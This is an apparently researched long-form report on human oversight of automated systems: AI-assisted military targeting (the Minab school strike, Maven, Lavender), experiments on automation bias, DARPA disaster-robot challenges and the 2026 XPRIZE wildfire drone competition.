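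The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labelled the building as a military target, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

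Most of what is known about the software's role comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to reporters. They said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

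The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a New York Times report as saying that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. Either the officials' image was somewhat older or less clear, or they missed something already visible.

People had wrongly labelled the school as a naval base years earlier, and the software passed the label on. None of these accounts alleges that image-recognition software confused the two. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The former officials who spoke to Semafor also blame people rather than AI. Both may be right about the origin of the error, but they don't explain why nobody caught it. If the investigators' account is correct, the software contributed indirectly,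 because staff relied on it for a check it was not making.

Speed may also have mattered less than it first appears. The wrong label had gone uncorrected for about a decade, most of it before Maven became central to American targeting, so a slower process had already failed to catch the error. A few more hours in February would have helped only if someone had used them to look at a new image.

The school was also a fixed site, so under the time test there were years in which to check it. Commanders had a real reason to strike many targets at once, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but a surprise attack can be planned without leaving target checks to the last moment. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence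 in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military cannot use time pressure it created itself to excuse skipping precautions required by the laws of war. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence."

The full investigation could settle some of this. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said officials intended to hold back the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

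### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that a person may press it without enough information or time to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said that a faster process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

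According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted Congress to worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Small changes in the input can greatly change the output of a system that relies on statistical inference, so a reviewer who has seen it work well many times may be badly prepared for the next case.

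The hearing added arguments but no new facts about Minab. The five witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* came from universities, advocacy groups and research institutes, not from the Pentagon or Palantir. The most concrete evidence in the Military Times report is a May review by the Pentagon's inspector general. It found that the department's programme for preventing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Klasing said the military therefore has little ability to find out whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians.

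### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from *'Lavender'*, an article the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the article, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an air strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that about 10 percent of those marked were not militants.

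At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on the list. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. Checking that each person was male would have removed very few of the wrong names, because most of the misidentified people the officers described were also men.

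Republic World presents the 10 percent as an established "false positive rate", but the figure is an allegation and the term is wrong. The officers were describing the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, whereas a false positive rate is the share of all innocent people whom a system marks. In a territory of more than two million people, a false positive rate of 10 percent would have produced around 200,000 wrong names, several times the length of the reported list.

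The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since a database that combines several signs of membership could produce something very like a rating. Whether approvals took 20 seconds is a more straightforward question of fact. The six officers' testimony is serious evidence, but they were anonymous and could not speak for every unit. Time-stamped approval records would settle the question, if the system kept them and the military released them.

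### Experiments on automation bias

Patriot crews showed something like automation bias in 2003. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then receive advice from a human analyst or an AI program, described as either more or less competent, and change their answer.

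People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the program. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This could be a problem for armies that plan to give everyone a short course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign experience at random, so those who knew most may also have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their answers put no lives at risk.

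*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a second study of the same size, measured opinions rather than mistakes. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Support was higher when a person stayed involved, so software like Maven may meet less public resistance than a fully autonomous weapon, even if the person approving its targets hardly looks at them.

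Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions under pressure closer to that of combat in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images and had to say whether one of them showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. The images passed so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt themselves, so an analyst with ten minutes to study a still photograph might be less likely to reverse a decision.

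In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without a time limit. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases bad advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts move further towards the wrong answer.

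These experiments all test what happens when a machine gives bad advice. Psychologists call following such advice an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it an error of omission. The mistake at Minab was reportedly an error of omission, because staff trusted the software to warn them and it didn't. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues studied both kinds of error in a simulated cockpit. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and crews of two made as many mistakes as people working alone. A second signature on a target file may therefore add less safety than it seems to, especially if both people look at the same screen.

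### Does faster analysis leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of targeting software reply that it takes over the dull work and leaves people free for the hard questions. It can, but the time people have to check each target also depends on how many targets the commander asks for. In a hypothetical example, ten analysts each work 12 hours a day, and every target takes two hours to prepare and one hour to check, so they can handle 40 targets a day. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes and the number of targets stays at 40, each target can get almost three hours of checking. If the commander asks for 400 targets instead, each gets 13 minutes of checking.

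The software saves time, and the commander decides how to use that time. In Iran, the available evidence suggests that commanders used most of it for more targets. The first day's order was for an overwhelming attack, and most of the staff who specialised in civilian harm had gone. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the hearing, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. He said leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

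*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of the first American experiments with Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after its introduction, though this alone doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase.

One piece of evidence suggests that software can speed up checking targets as well as proposing them. After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But this account comes from one unnamed person and gives no detection rate, and staff who know about the new check may rely on it as they relied on the old one. The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would be more useful, but no public account of the campaign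 seems to give it.

Another version of the reply favours pre-delegation. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, by a retired American general and the head of a defence technology company, argues that a commander who sets limits beforehand may judge better than a tired operator in the last few seconds. It notes that the Army could consider a gunner ready for battle who identified 80 percent of vehicles correctly on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent. The two figures come from different tests, and Maven's 60 percent shows how far performance can fall outside the laboratory. The argument about timing is sound, but it makes the check before a campaign more important, and that check failed at Minab.

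### Can better displays, training or a minimum time help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The rule would add little scrutiny to target lists, which it was not written for. One person could spend five seconds on each of 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The officers who described Lavender reported taking 20 seconds per target and still regarded their approval as a rubber stamp.

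A forced delay can reduce overreliance on AI if people have something to do during it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made 199 participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. Participants least liked the designs that reduced it most, so commanders in a hurry would probably be tempted to switch them off.

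The evidence for training is mixed. It made Skitka's participants less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing a missing warning. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation. That helps when the recommendation looks odd, but a recommendation to strike a building labelled as naval beside a naval base looks reasonable. Showing the analyst when the newest image was taken and when someone last confirmed the label would at least give them a reason to be suspicious.

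The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the military for five years to verify targets against a second source that does not come exclusively from AI. The source would also have to be independent of the original database, or a reviewer could confirm an old mistake with another copy of it. For a fixed building, a recent satellite image would often be enough. If checking an image takes five minutes, seven people working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. Centcom's civilian-harm team had more than seven people before the cuts.

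## Robots for nuclear accidents and collapsed tunnels: the DARPA challenges of 2012 to 2021

In a nuclear accident or a collapsed tunnel, people usually have hours to decide what to do. Radiation or loose rock keeps them out, and thick walls cut the radio link to any robot they send in. DARPA based two prize competitions on these problems, the Robotics Challenge (2012 to 2015) and the Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021). Both rewarded robots that needed little guidance because operators could lose contact with them, not because people would decide too slowly.

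### Fukushima in March 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and knocked out almost all its electricity. The cooling pumps stopped, and operators could no longer open valves from the control room. Pressure rose in the containment, the sealed vessel around reactor 1. Somebody had to enter the building and open two valves by hand to release the pressure.

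Two workers opened one valve the next morning. Two more set out for the other but turned back when the radiation approached 1,000 millisieverts an hour. At that rate, a person would have reached the emergency workers' limit of 100 millisieverts in six minutes. Colleagues opened the valve from a distance with a portable air compressor, and the pressure fell at about 14:30. An hour later, hydrogen exploded and tore the top off the building.

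The explosion came almost exactly a day after the tsunami. A person with a working remote-controlled robot could have spent an hour on that valve and still finished well before then. This might not have prevented the explosion, because the fuel had begun to melt on the first evening and was already producing hydrogen. To save the fuel in reactor 1, someone would have had to restore cooling within about three hours.

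Nobody had a suitable robot at hand. Japan had funded nuclear emergency robots after an accident at Tokaimura in 1999, but the programme lapsed and nobody maintained the machines. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings were American PackBots, small tracked machines built for jobs such as bomb disposal. They went in on 17 April, 37 days after the tsunami, to take pictures and measure radiation. Quince, a Japanese robot that could climb stairs, followed in June. It trailed a communication cable because radio worked poorly inside the building. In October the cable failed on an upper floor of reactor building 2, and the operators had to abandon the robot.

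People needed a robot that was close by, could turn a valve and could communicate through concrete. Faster decisions would have made little difference here.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in response to Fukushima, arguing that some disasters are too dangerous for "timely and effective human response". It wanted robots with what it called task-level autonomy. An operator would say "open the door", and the robot would find the handle, apply the right force and move its limbs by itself. DARPA contrasted this with teleoperation, in which a person directs each movement. It also wanted people with little or no robotics training to be able to run the robots.

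At the Trials in December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight separate tasks and had four hours in total. The best team, SCHAFT from Tokyo, scored 27 points out of 32. The robots had safety lines to catch them and cables for power and data. For the Finals in June 2015, DARPA removed the lines and cables, cut the time to one hour and banned people from helping a robot that fell.

Each robot in the Finals had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The surprise task involved a switch on one day and a plug on the other.

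DARPA also put a device between the operators and the robot to degrade their communication link. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) gives the device's settings for the Trials. In *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, who competed in the Finals, give the settings used there.

| | Operator to robot | Robot to operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, good minutes | 1 Mbit/s, 50 ms delay | 1 Mbit/s, 50 ms delay |
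| Trials, bad minutes | 100 kbit/s, 500 ms delay | 100 kbit/s, 500 ms delay |
| Finals, outdoors | 9.6 kbit/s | 300 Mbit/s |
| Finals, indoors | 9.6 kbit/s | 9.6 kbit/s, with one-second bursts at 300 Mbit/s |

At the Trials, operators waited at least a second to see the result of a command during minutes when the connection was poor. This was several times the delay at which the joystick drivers tested by Chen and colleagues began to lose speed and accuracy. At the Finals, communication was more restricted when the robots were indoors. A one-megabyte photograph takes almost 14 minutes to send at 9.6 kbit/s, but less than three hundredths of a second in one of the faster bursts. Operators therefore got a good view for a moment and then very little until the next burst.

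According to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov and colleagues, 2018), DARPA degraded the link to encourage operators to supervise an autonomous robot instead of steering it. Suppose a task takes 12 movements and the operator waits an average of 20 seconds for a fresh picture before each one (both figures are invented). The operator then waits four minutes per task, or 16 minutes over the four indoor tasks. If the robot can do each task on a single command, the total wait falls to 80 seconds.

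The incentive weakened during the run because the bursts became more frequent and the blackouts stopped after 45 minutes. DARPA ranked teams by points and used time only to break ties, so a team could wait for its pictures without losing points as long as it finished within the hour.

### What the operators still did

Three teams completed all eight tasks. Team KAIST from South Korea won the $2 million first prize with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

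| Team | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |

Thirteen of the 23 teams scored four points or fewer, and four of these scored none. Several robots fell over on camera.

Schwarz and his colleagues at the University of Bonn entered as NimbRo Rescue with Momaro, a robot with two arms and four legs that end in wheels. They acknowledge that the tasks were "beyond the state of the art of autonomous robotics", and they built their system around human operators. Two main operators controlled the upper and lower body, and seven more supported them. Using nine people for one robot put the fan-out far below one, although the team says two people could have managed.

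For the driving task, one operator sat at a gaming steering wheel with a pedal. The robot's hand copied the turns of the wheel, and its leg pressed the accelerator. To open the door, one operator used a joystick to line the robot up, and another used a motion controller to put its hand under the handle. Raising the robot on its legs then lifted the handle.

Turning the valve came closest to what DARPA had in mind. An operator marked the valve's position in a three-dimensional picture and started a series of prepared movements. People still checked the gripper's alignment through the hand camera and corrected it if necessary. The robot could turn its hand by only 286 degrees, so it had to let go and grip again to complete a full turn. The task took 3 minutes 13 seconds on the first day and 3 minutes 27 seconds on the second, including the drive from the previous task.

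The door task took 2 minutes 25 seconds on the first day and 27 seconds on the second. The robot had stood too far away on the first day and missed the handle, so most of the improvement probably came from people positioning it better. But in the second run, an operator's mistake ruined the robot's exit from the vehicle.

The team dealt with the poor link partly by sending less data. Once a second, the robot sent its joint positions, a tiny compressed picture and up to 125 points outlining its hand and nearby objects. It also sent the loudness recorded by a microphone in its hand, so the operators could tell whether the drill was running. This let people keep control indoors, much as a fibre-optic cable lets a Ukrainian pilot do so under jamming. DARPA had degraded the link to promote autonomy, but teams could also earn points through better compression.

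Four of the five best teams, including KAIST, used robots that could move on wheels or tracks as well as legs, which made them faster on flat ground and less likely to fall. The Robot Report points out that DARPA set no standard for the operators' controls, and that some worked much better than others. Stability, controls, communication and practice all affected the ranking, so it can't show how much autonomy contributed.

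### The Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge sent robots into tunnels, city basements and caves, where radio hardly reaches past the first few bends. Teams used groups of robots to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. *CERBERUS* (2022) explains that only one person, the human supervisor, could manage the robots during a run. But at the Robotics Challenge, a team could put nine people on one robot.

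DARPA held the final in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern, a former limestone mine in Kentucky. DARPA's guide set two 30-minute preliminary runs and one 60-minute prize run, with only the prize run deciding the ranking.

A robot usually explored by building a map with a laser scanner and marking every edge where mapped ground met unknown space. It went to one of these edges, extended the map and chose the next. When its software detected what looked like one of the listed objects, the robot stored a picture and the object's position. The supervisor looked at the picture and decided whether to report the object to DARPA's scoring system through the team's base station.

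A report counted only if it named the right object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Satellite navigation does not work underground, so the robots had to rely on their own maps, in which small errors grow with distance. If a map is rotated by just over half a degree, an object 500 metres away is 5 metres out of place.

The robots also had to get their reports out. Many carried small radio relays and dropped them along the way, each passing the signal to the next. A robot could go beyond the last relay, but it had to come back within range to report what it had found. At half a metre per second (a speed invented for this example), a robot that finds a dummy 200 metres past the last relay needs almost seven minutes to return to it, and the find scores no points if the run ends first.

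*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winners combined relays with a rover connected by cable. They used only a few relays, partly because their robots could work reliably alone and partly because placing more would have overloaded the supervisor. Such overload is plausible. If detectors send four false alarms for every real object, a supervisor who confirms 23 objects has to check 115 pictures, which takes 38 of the 60 minutes at 20 seconds each.

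The robots could correct some of their own mistakes. One of the team's walking robots lost track of its height, so its map showed the ground rising to its knees and its software could not find a way forward. The software detected the fault, cleared the map and planned again without the supervisor's help.

The final scores show how hard the course still was. DARPA had hidden 40 objects.

| Team | Objects located |
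|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

CERBERUS won the tie because it had made its last successful report earlier. Both leading teams missed 17 objects.

### How often the supervisor had to step in

The robots were far more independent than Momaro, but supervisors did more than approve pictures. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) gives a run-by-run account by CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a Czech and Canadian team. In one run, a tracked robot went down a staircase by itself after the operator had confirmed that it could. It explored about 150 metres of the lower floor, then turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all its remaining relays, which the team had forgotten to include in the robot's model of its own shape.

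On the floor above, the operator guided another robot from point to point because he feared its faulty motor controllers would get it stuck. About 40 minutes into a run, he used a joystick to drive a robot with a bad position estimate to a spot where it could relay signals for the others. During a power cut, he lost half his screens and contact with most of the robots, while the battery-powered equipment underground kept working.

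Team Explorer planned for this mixture by using what *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) calls sliding autonomy, in which the operator could give a robot more or less freedom depending on the task.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) tested most directly whether the supervisor helped, comparing robots with and without an operator in 16 missions modelled on the challenge. Teams with an operator found more objects and covered more ground overall, but in routine conditions the robots did about as well alone. Operators helped mainly by sending robots to promising areas and getting them through awkward places. Outdoors, for example, the software detected a huge unexplored space in every direction and sometimes got stuck. One operator said the system's reliability was "still not there" and that this added to the stress.

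DARPA's one-supervisor rule created much of the pressure for autonomy. A mine rescue team with ten trained operators could assign one to each robot, at least while the communication relays worked. The rule was a sensible way to test autonomy, and skilled operators are also scarce in real emergencies, but it made a shortage of operators a condition of the research.

### Murphy's law of autonomy

Robin Murphy, an American roboticist, has helped bring robots to more than two dozen disasters since the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. Her field experience is less encouraging than the competitions. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, based on it what he called (Robin) Murphy's law of autonomy, which holds that robots in the field will be less autonomous than their designers intended, and that people will then lack good ways to coordinate with them and make up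 for the shortfall.

Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) argue in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* that developers underestimate how much their machines will need to coordinate with people. A robot designed to explore alone may have no convenient control for backing it out of a hole. If it gets stuck, the operator is worse off than with a simpler robot that has a good joystick.

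Murphy (2019) uses two mine disasters from 2007 to show the demands on robot operators. At the Midas gold mine in Nevada, the operators had to interpret unfamiliar pictures, do the task and work with the rest of the rescue team, which together was more than they could handle. At Crandall Canyon in Utah, a robot had to go down a borehole and then across the mine floor, which required two quite different kinds of driving. Murphy adds that operators in a real disaster may be short of sleep, out of practice and working in protective clothing, and that they know the possible consequences of a mistake. Competitors in Louisville probably did not face these difficulties, though they had others.

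A Defense Science Board panel on autonomy, which Murphy co-chaired and Woods sat on, noted that the armed forces were using unmanned systems in relatively benign conditions, so the good results to date might not last.

DARPA had hoped for robots that untrained people could direct with simple commands, but the fourth-placed team in the Robotics Challenge used nine operators. In the Subterranean Challenge, people still had to rescue robots and tell real finds from false ones, even though the teams knew which objects to look for and had rehearsed for three years.

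But it is easier to find examples that fit the law than to test it. Robots in the early disasters had hardly any autonomy, so their troubles show that remote operation is hard, not that autonomy falls short of expectations. To test the law fairly, researchers would record before a deployment what the robot should do alone, then count how often people had to intervene. The 16 missions came close to this, and in routine conditions the robots managed without help. The law seems strongest where conditions differ from those the designers expected, as they normally do in a collapsed building.

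Adjustable controls like Team Explorer's let a person take over when the autonomy fell short, so such shortcomings don't by themselves mean that designers should aim for less autonomy. Remotely controlled robots also benefit from software that stops them before they hit an obstacle. Such software has existed since the 1960s, but many robots lack it because it needs extra sensors.

### What robots do now

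Crews at Fukushima still use robots because of the radiation, though the urgent decisions are long past. In February 2024, pilots flew small drones into the containment of reactor 1 while a snake-like robot carried a radio relay for the drones. That November, operators in a remote control room used a telescopic rod about 22 metres long to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel from reactor 2. The sample weighed 0.7 grams, and a second one, retrieved in April 2025, was smaller.

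About 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remain in the three damaged reactors, roughly a billion times the combined weight of the two samples. In July 2025 the plant's owner, TEPCO, said large-scale removal would not begin before 2037, so in 2026 the work is still mainly surveying and sampling. Operators' decision speed has had little to do with the delays. Workers had to halt the first attempt at a sample in August 2024 because they had lined up sections of pipe in the wrong order, and the next attempt stopped when cameras failed.

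In these jobs, operators control the robots remotely with some automatic assistance, such as keeping a drone steady. Remote control suits this work because the operators can stop for days to think, and a robot stuck in the only access pipe could block everyone's work.

In collapses and earthquakes, rescuers usually use drones to photograph the damage from above, and remotely driven tracked machines or cameras on cables to look into gaps in the rubble. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a Singaporean team released ten cockroaches carrying cameras and electrodes that let engineers steer them, but they found no survivors.

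Autonomy from the Subterranean Challenge has been easier to introduce in routine inspection than in disaster response. The Swiss company that makes the walking robots used by CERBERUS sells them to industrial plants, where they patrol a known route and read the same gauges every day. A plant that has already been mapped is much more predictable than one where there has just been an explosion. DARPA went on to run a competition in which robots assess casualties as well as find them.

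Laboratory robots have also improved at the more physical tasks of 2015. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) traces the work of IHMC, the Florida institute that came second in the Robotics Challenge. In 2014 and 2015, its operators relied on teleoperation and scripted movements. By 2026, its humanoid Alex could repeatedly go through doors automatically and could sort objects between two tables. IHMC adapted the door routine to its break room door in a separate exercise.

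The US Office of Naval Research paid for much of this work through grants such as SquadBot, so research that began with Fukushima now serves military aims too. A robot like Alex might have reached the second valve in 2011, but only if someone had kept one charged within a few hours' drive and practised with it.

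## Wildfire drones: finding and putting out a fire in ten minutes

The operators at Fukushima had hours to decide what to do, but a wildfire in dry, windy weather can outgrow a single fire crew in about 15 minutes. Speed is therefore the main reason people give for wanting firefighting drones that act by themselves. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, offered $3.5 million for a system that could find and put out a fire within ten minutes. Three teams tried in Alaska in June 2026, and none of them won.

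### How fast a fire grows

A rule of thumb published by the fire researchers Miguel Cruz and Martin Alexander in 2019 puts the forward speed of a fire in dry forest or shrubland at about 10 percent of the wind speed. In a wind of 30 km/h, that is 50 metres a minute. A new fire needs time to get there, and Canada's official fire behaviour model assumes that one started from a single point in open country reaches 90 percent of its final speed after 20 minutes. If the burnt area is three times as long as it is wide (an assumption), the fire grows like this:

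| Time since ignition | Length | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 11 m | 30 square metres |
| 5 min | 60 m | 0.1 hectares |
| 10 min | 200 m | 1.1 hectares |
| 15 min | 390 m | 4 hectares |
| 20 min | 610 m | 10 hectares |
| 40 min | 1,570 m | 65 hectares |

A contributor to *Thresholds for test fires* (2019), an online XPRIZE discussion about the competition's design, wrote that a fire becomes much harder to manage once it exceeds 5 to 10 acres (2 to 4 hectares). The fire in the table reaches that size after 12 to 15 minutes, which is roughly the decision time in this example.

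Other fires allow more time or none at all. In XPRIZE's *Time limit for competing teams to extinguish a test fire*, another online discussion, contributors objected that the right limit depends on how a fire behaves. One cited the 1991 Oakland Hills fire. Firefighters were already there, mopping up a small fire from the day before, when the wind carried an ember into fresh fuel and started a new fire that killed more than 20 people.

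### Where the time goes

According to PG&E (2026), a Californian power company that co-sponsored the competition, ten minutes is four times faster than current best practice, which implies about 40 minutes today. As an invented example, suppose 12 of those minutes pass before anyone notices the smoke, 4 while the caller and the dispatcher work out where it is, 4 while a crew gets ready, 17 on the road and 3 before the water flows. In almost any realistic breakdown, the decision to send someone takes a minute or two at most, so the big savings have to come from noticing the fire sooner and getting there faster.

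PG&E argues that wildfires now exceed what "traditional human-driven systems can handle." That is true of crews who have to drive to the fire, but a person can look at an image and press a button without travelling there.

When the competition began, the head of the US Fire Administration also hoped the technology would spare firefighters exhaustion and contact with carcinogenic chemicals, according to Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023). Remotely piloted drones would also provide this protection.

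### The task in Alaska

Each system had to watch 1,000 square kilometres of wild country for eight hours, during which the organisers would light up to three fires. It had to find and put out each fire within ten minutes of ignition, without human intervention, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) and its award announcement. XPRIZE's *Addressing Regulatory Barriers* describes a more lenient early design, in which timing started only when the fire was moving or had reached 2 metres across.

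A square of that area is about 32 km wide, and its corners are 22 km from the centre. If detection takes five minutes, a drone based at the centre would have to fly at almost 270 km/h to reach a corner in the remaining five. At a more ordinary 72 km/h it covers 6 km in five minutes, so a team would need at least eleven launch sites to cover the square.

The organisers also lit decoys, such as campfires and barbecues, which the drones had to leave alone. XPRIZE first considered having the drones ignore any fire below a certain size, but contributors to the 2019 discussion pointed out that farmers and foresters deliberately light large ones. Experts then told XPRIZE's staff that movement might be a better sign of a wildfire, since a campfire stays where it is.

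However, watching a fire for two minutes to see whether it moves would use up a fifth of the ten-minute limit. The rule therefore tests whether a system can tell a dangerous fire from a harmless one early, when they look most alike. It doesn't test everything a real system would need to know. For example, a prescribed burn also spreads, so a drone may need a list of burn permits to recognise it. A system can also pass the decoy test by detecting nothing, so a pass is informative only if the team also finds the real fire.

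### From 29 teams to three

Mouallem, who attended the finals, writes in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the track began with 29 qualified teams. Fifteen reached the semifinals, and XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field. In January 2026, it named five finalists, who shared $750,000.

FireSwarm Solutions, from Canada, then withdrew to focus on getting its product to customers, and Data Blanket also dropped out. AURA Foresight, a merger of two former semifinalists from Britain and Australia, took a vacant place only weeks before the tests. Wildfire Quest, a team of Californian high school students and professional drone companies, went to Alaska but withdrew hours before its turn, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why.

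That left AURA, the German company Dryad Networks and Anduril, an American defence company. Each had a different way of finding the fire:

- **Anduril** used infrared sensors on a tower and on aircraft. Its software, Lattice, combined their data and sent the nearest drone to drop balls of fire retardant.
- **Dryad** put out 170 solar-powered sensors that detect gases from smouldering wood. One drone then checked the spot with an infrared camera, and another brought the suppressant.
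- **AURA** mounted cameras on boom lifts and used off-the-shelf drones, an approach one of its leaders compared to shopping at Home Depot. The cameras located smoke by triangulation, a small drone inspected it, and larger drones carried balloons of suppressant.

Anduril missed its first two test fires. The judges then gave it the option to withdraw or to demonstrate only its suppression drones, but it chose to try again with less than two of its eight hours left.

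The award announcement from XPRIZE (2026) lists these results:

| Team | Award | What XPRIZE credited |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $1.2 million, plus a $1 million bonus | A connected system from detection to suppression; the bonus was for rapid and precise detection |
| Dryad | $800,000 | End-to-end autonomy |
| AURA Foresight | $500,000 | Autonomous detection within ten minutes |

Anduril missed two fires but won the detection prize, which suggests that its third attempt went better. XPRIZE's announcement gives no detection times for that attempt, and it is unclear how the other two teams' sensors compared.

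The three teams received $3.5 million in total, coincidentally the same amount as the unclaimed grand prize. T&D World, a power-industry trade magazine, reports $2.5 million for the same track, apparently because it leaves out the bonus. XPRIZE's overall total of $4.55 million also includes a separate competition for detecting fires from satellites.

### What went wrong

Detection was the first obstacle. Dryad Networks states in *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) that it detected and verified the target fire in "12 minutes or less". At the upper end of that range, detection and verification alone would exceed the ten-minute limit.

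The size of the area probably explains much of the delay. If Dryad had spread its sensors evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, they would have stood about 2.4 km apart, and smoke from a fire midway between four of them would have had to drift 1.7 km to reach one. In a wind of 5 metres per second that takes almost six minutes, if the wind blows towards a sensor. Cameras don't have to wait for the smoke to reach them, but they need a clear view and accurate aim. An aiming error of half a degree misplaces a fire 10 km away by almost 90 metres.

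According to Mouallem, Anduril also had trouble getting its machines to produce a consistent picture of what they detected. Combining sensors involves a trade-off between missed fires and false alarms. Suppose two sensors each independently detect 80 percent of new fires in time. Software that acts on an alarm from either sensor will catch 96 percent of fires, but it will also send a drone after every false alarm. Software that waits for both sensors will catch only 64 percent.

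Then the drones have to put the fire out. Dryad says its suppression drone hit the target accurately and the system ignored the decoys, but it doesn't claim to have extinguished the fire within the limit. The drone can carry up to 100 litres. In the first table, the fire's edge is about 450 metres long after ten minutes, so 100 litres is roughly a glass of water per metre. If the fire spread at a tenth of that speed, the drone could drop more than 2 litres per metre, which might help.

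Wind weakens the case for the ten-minute target. A drone that arrives after ten minutes may be too late on the windy days that produce the worst fires, while a crew may have longer than that on calm days. Dryad's chief executive acknowledges that drones are largely ineffective against an established fire. The test fires in Alaska were controlled burns, with volunteers standing by to put out whatever the drones missed, so even if the drones had put out every fire, the tests would not have shown how they cope with a fast-moving one.

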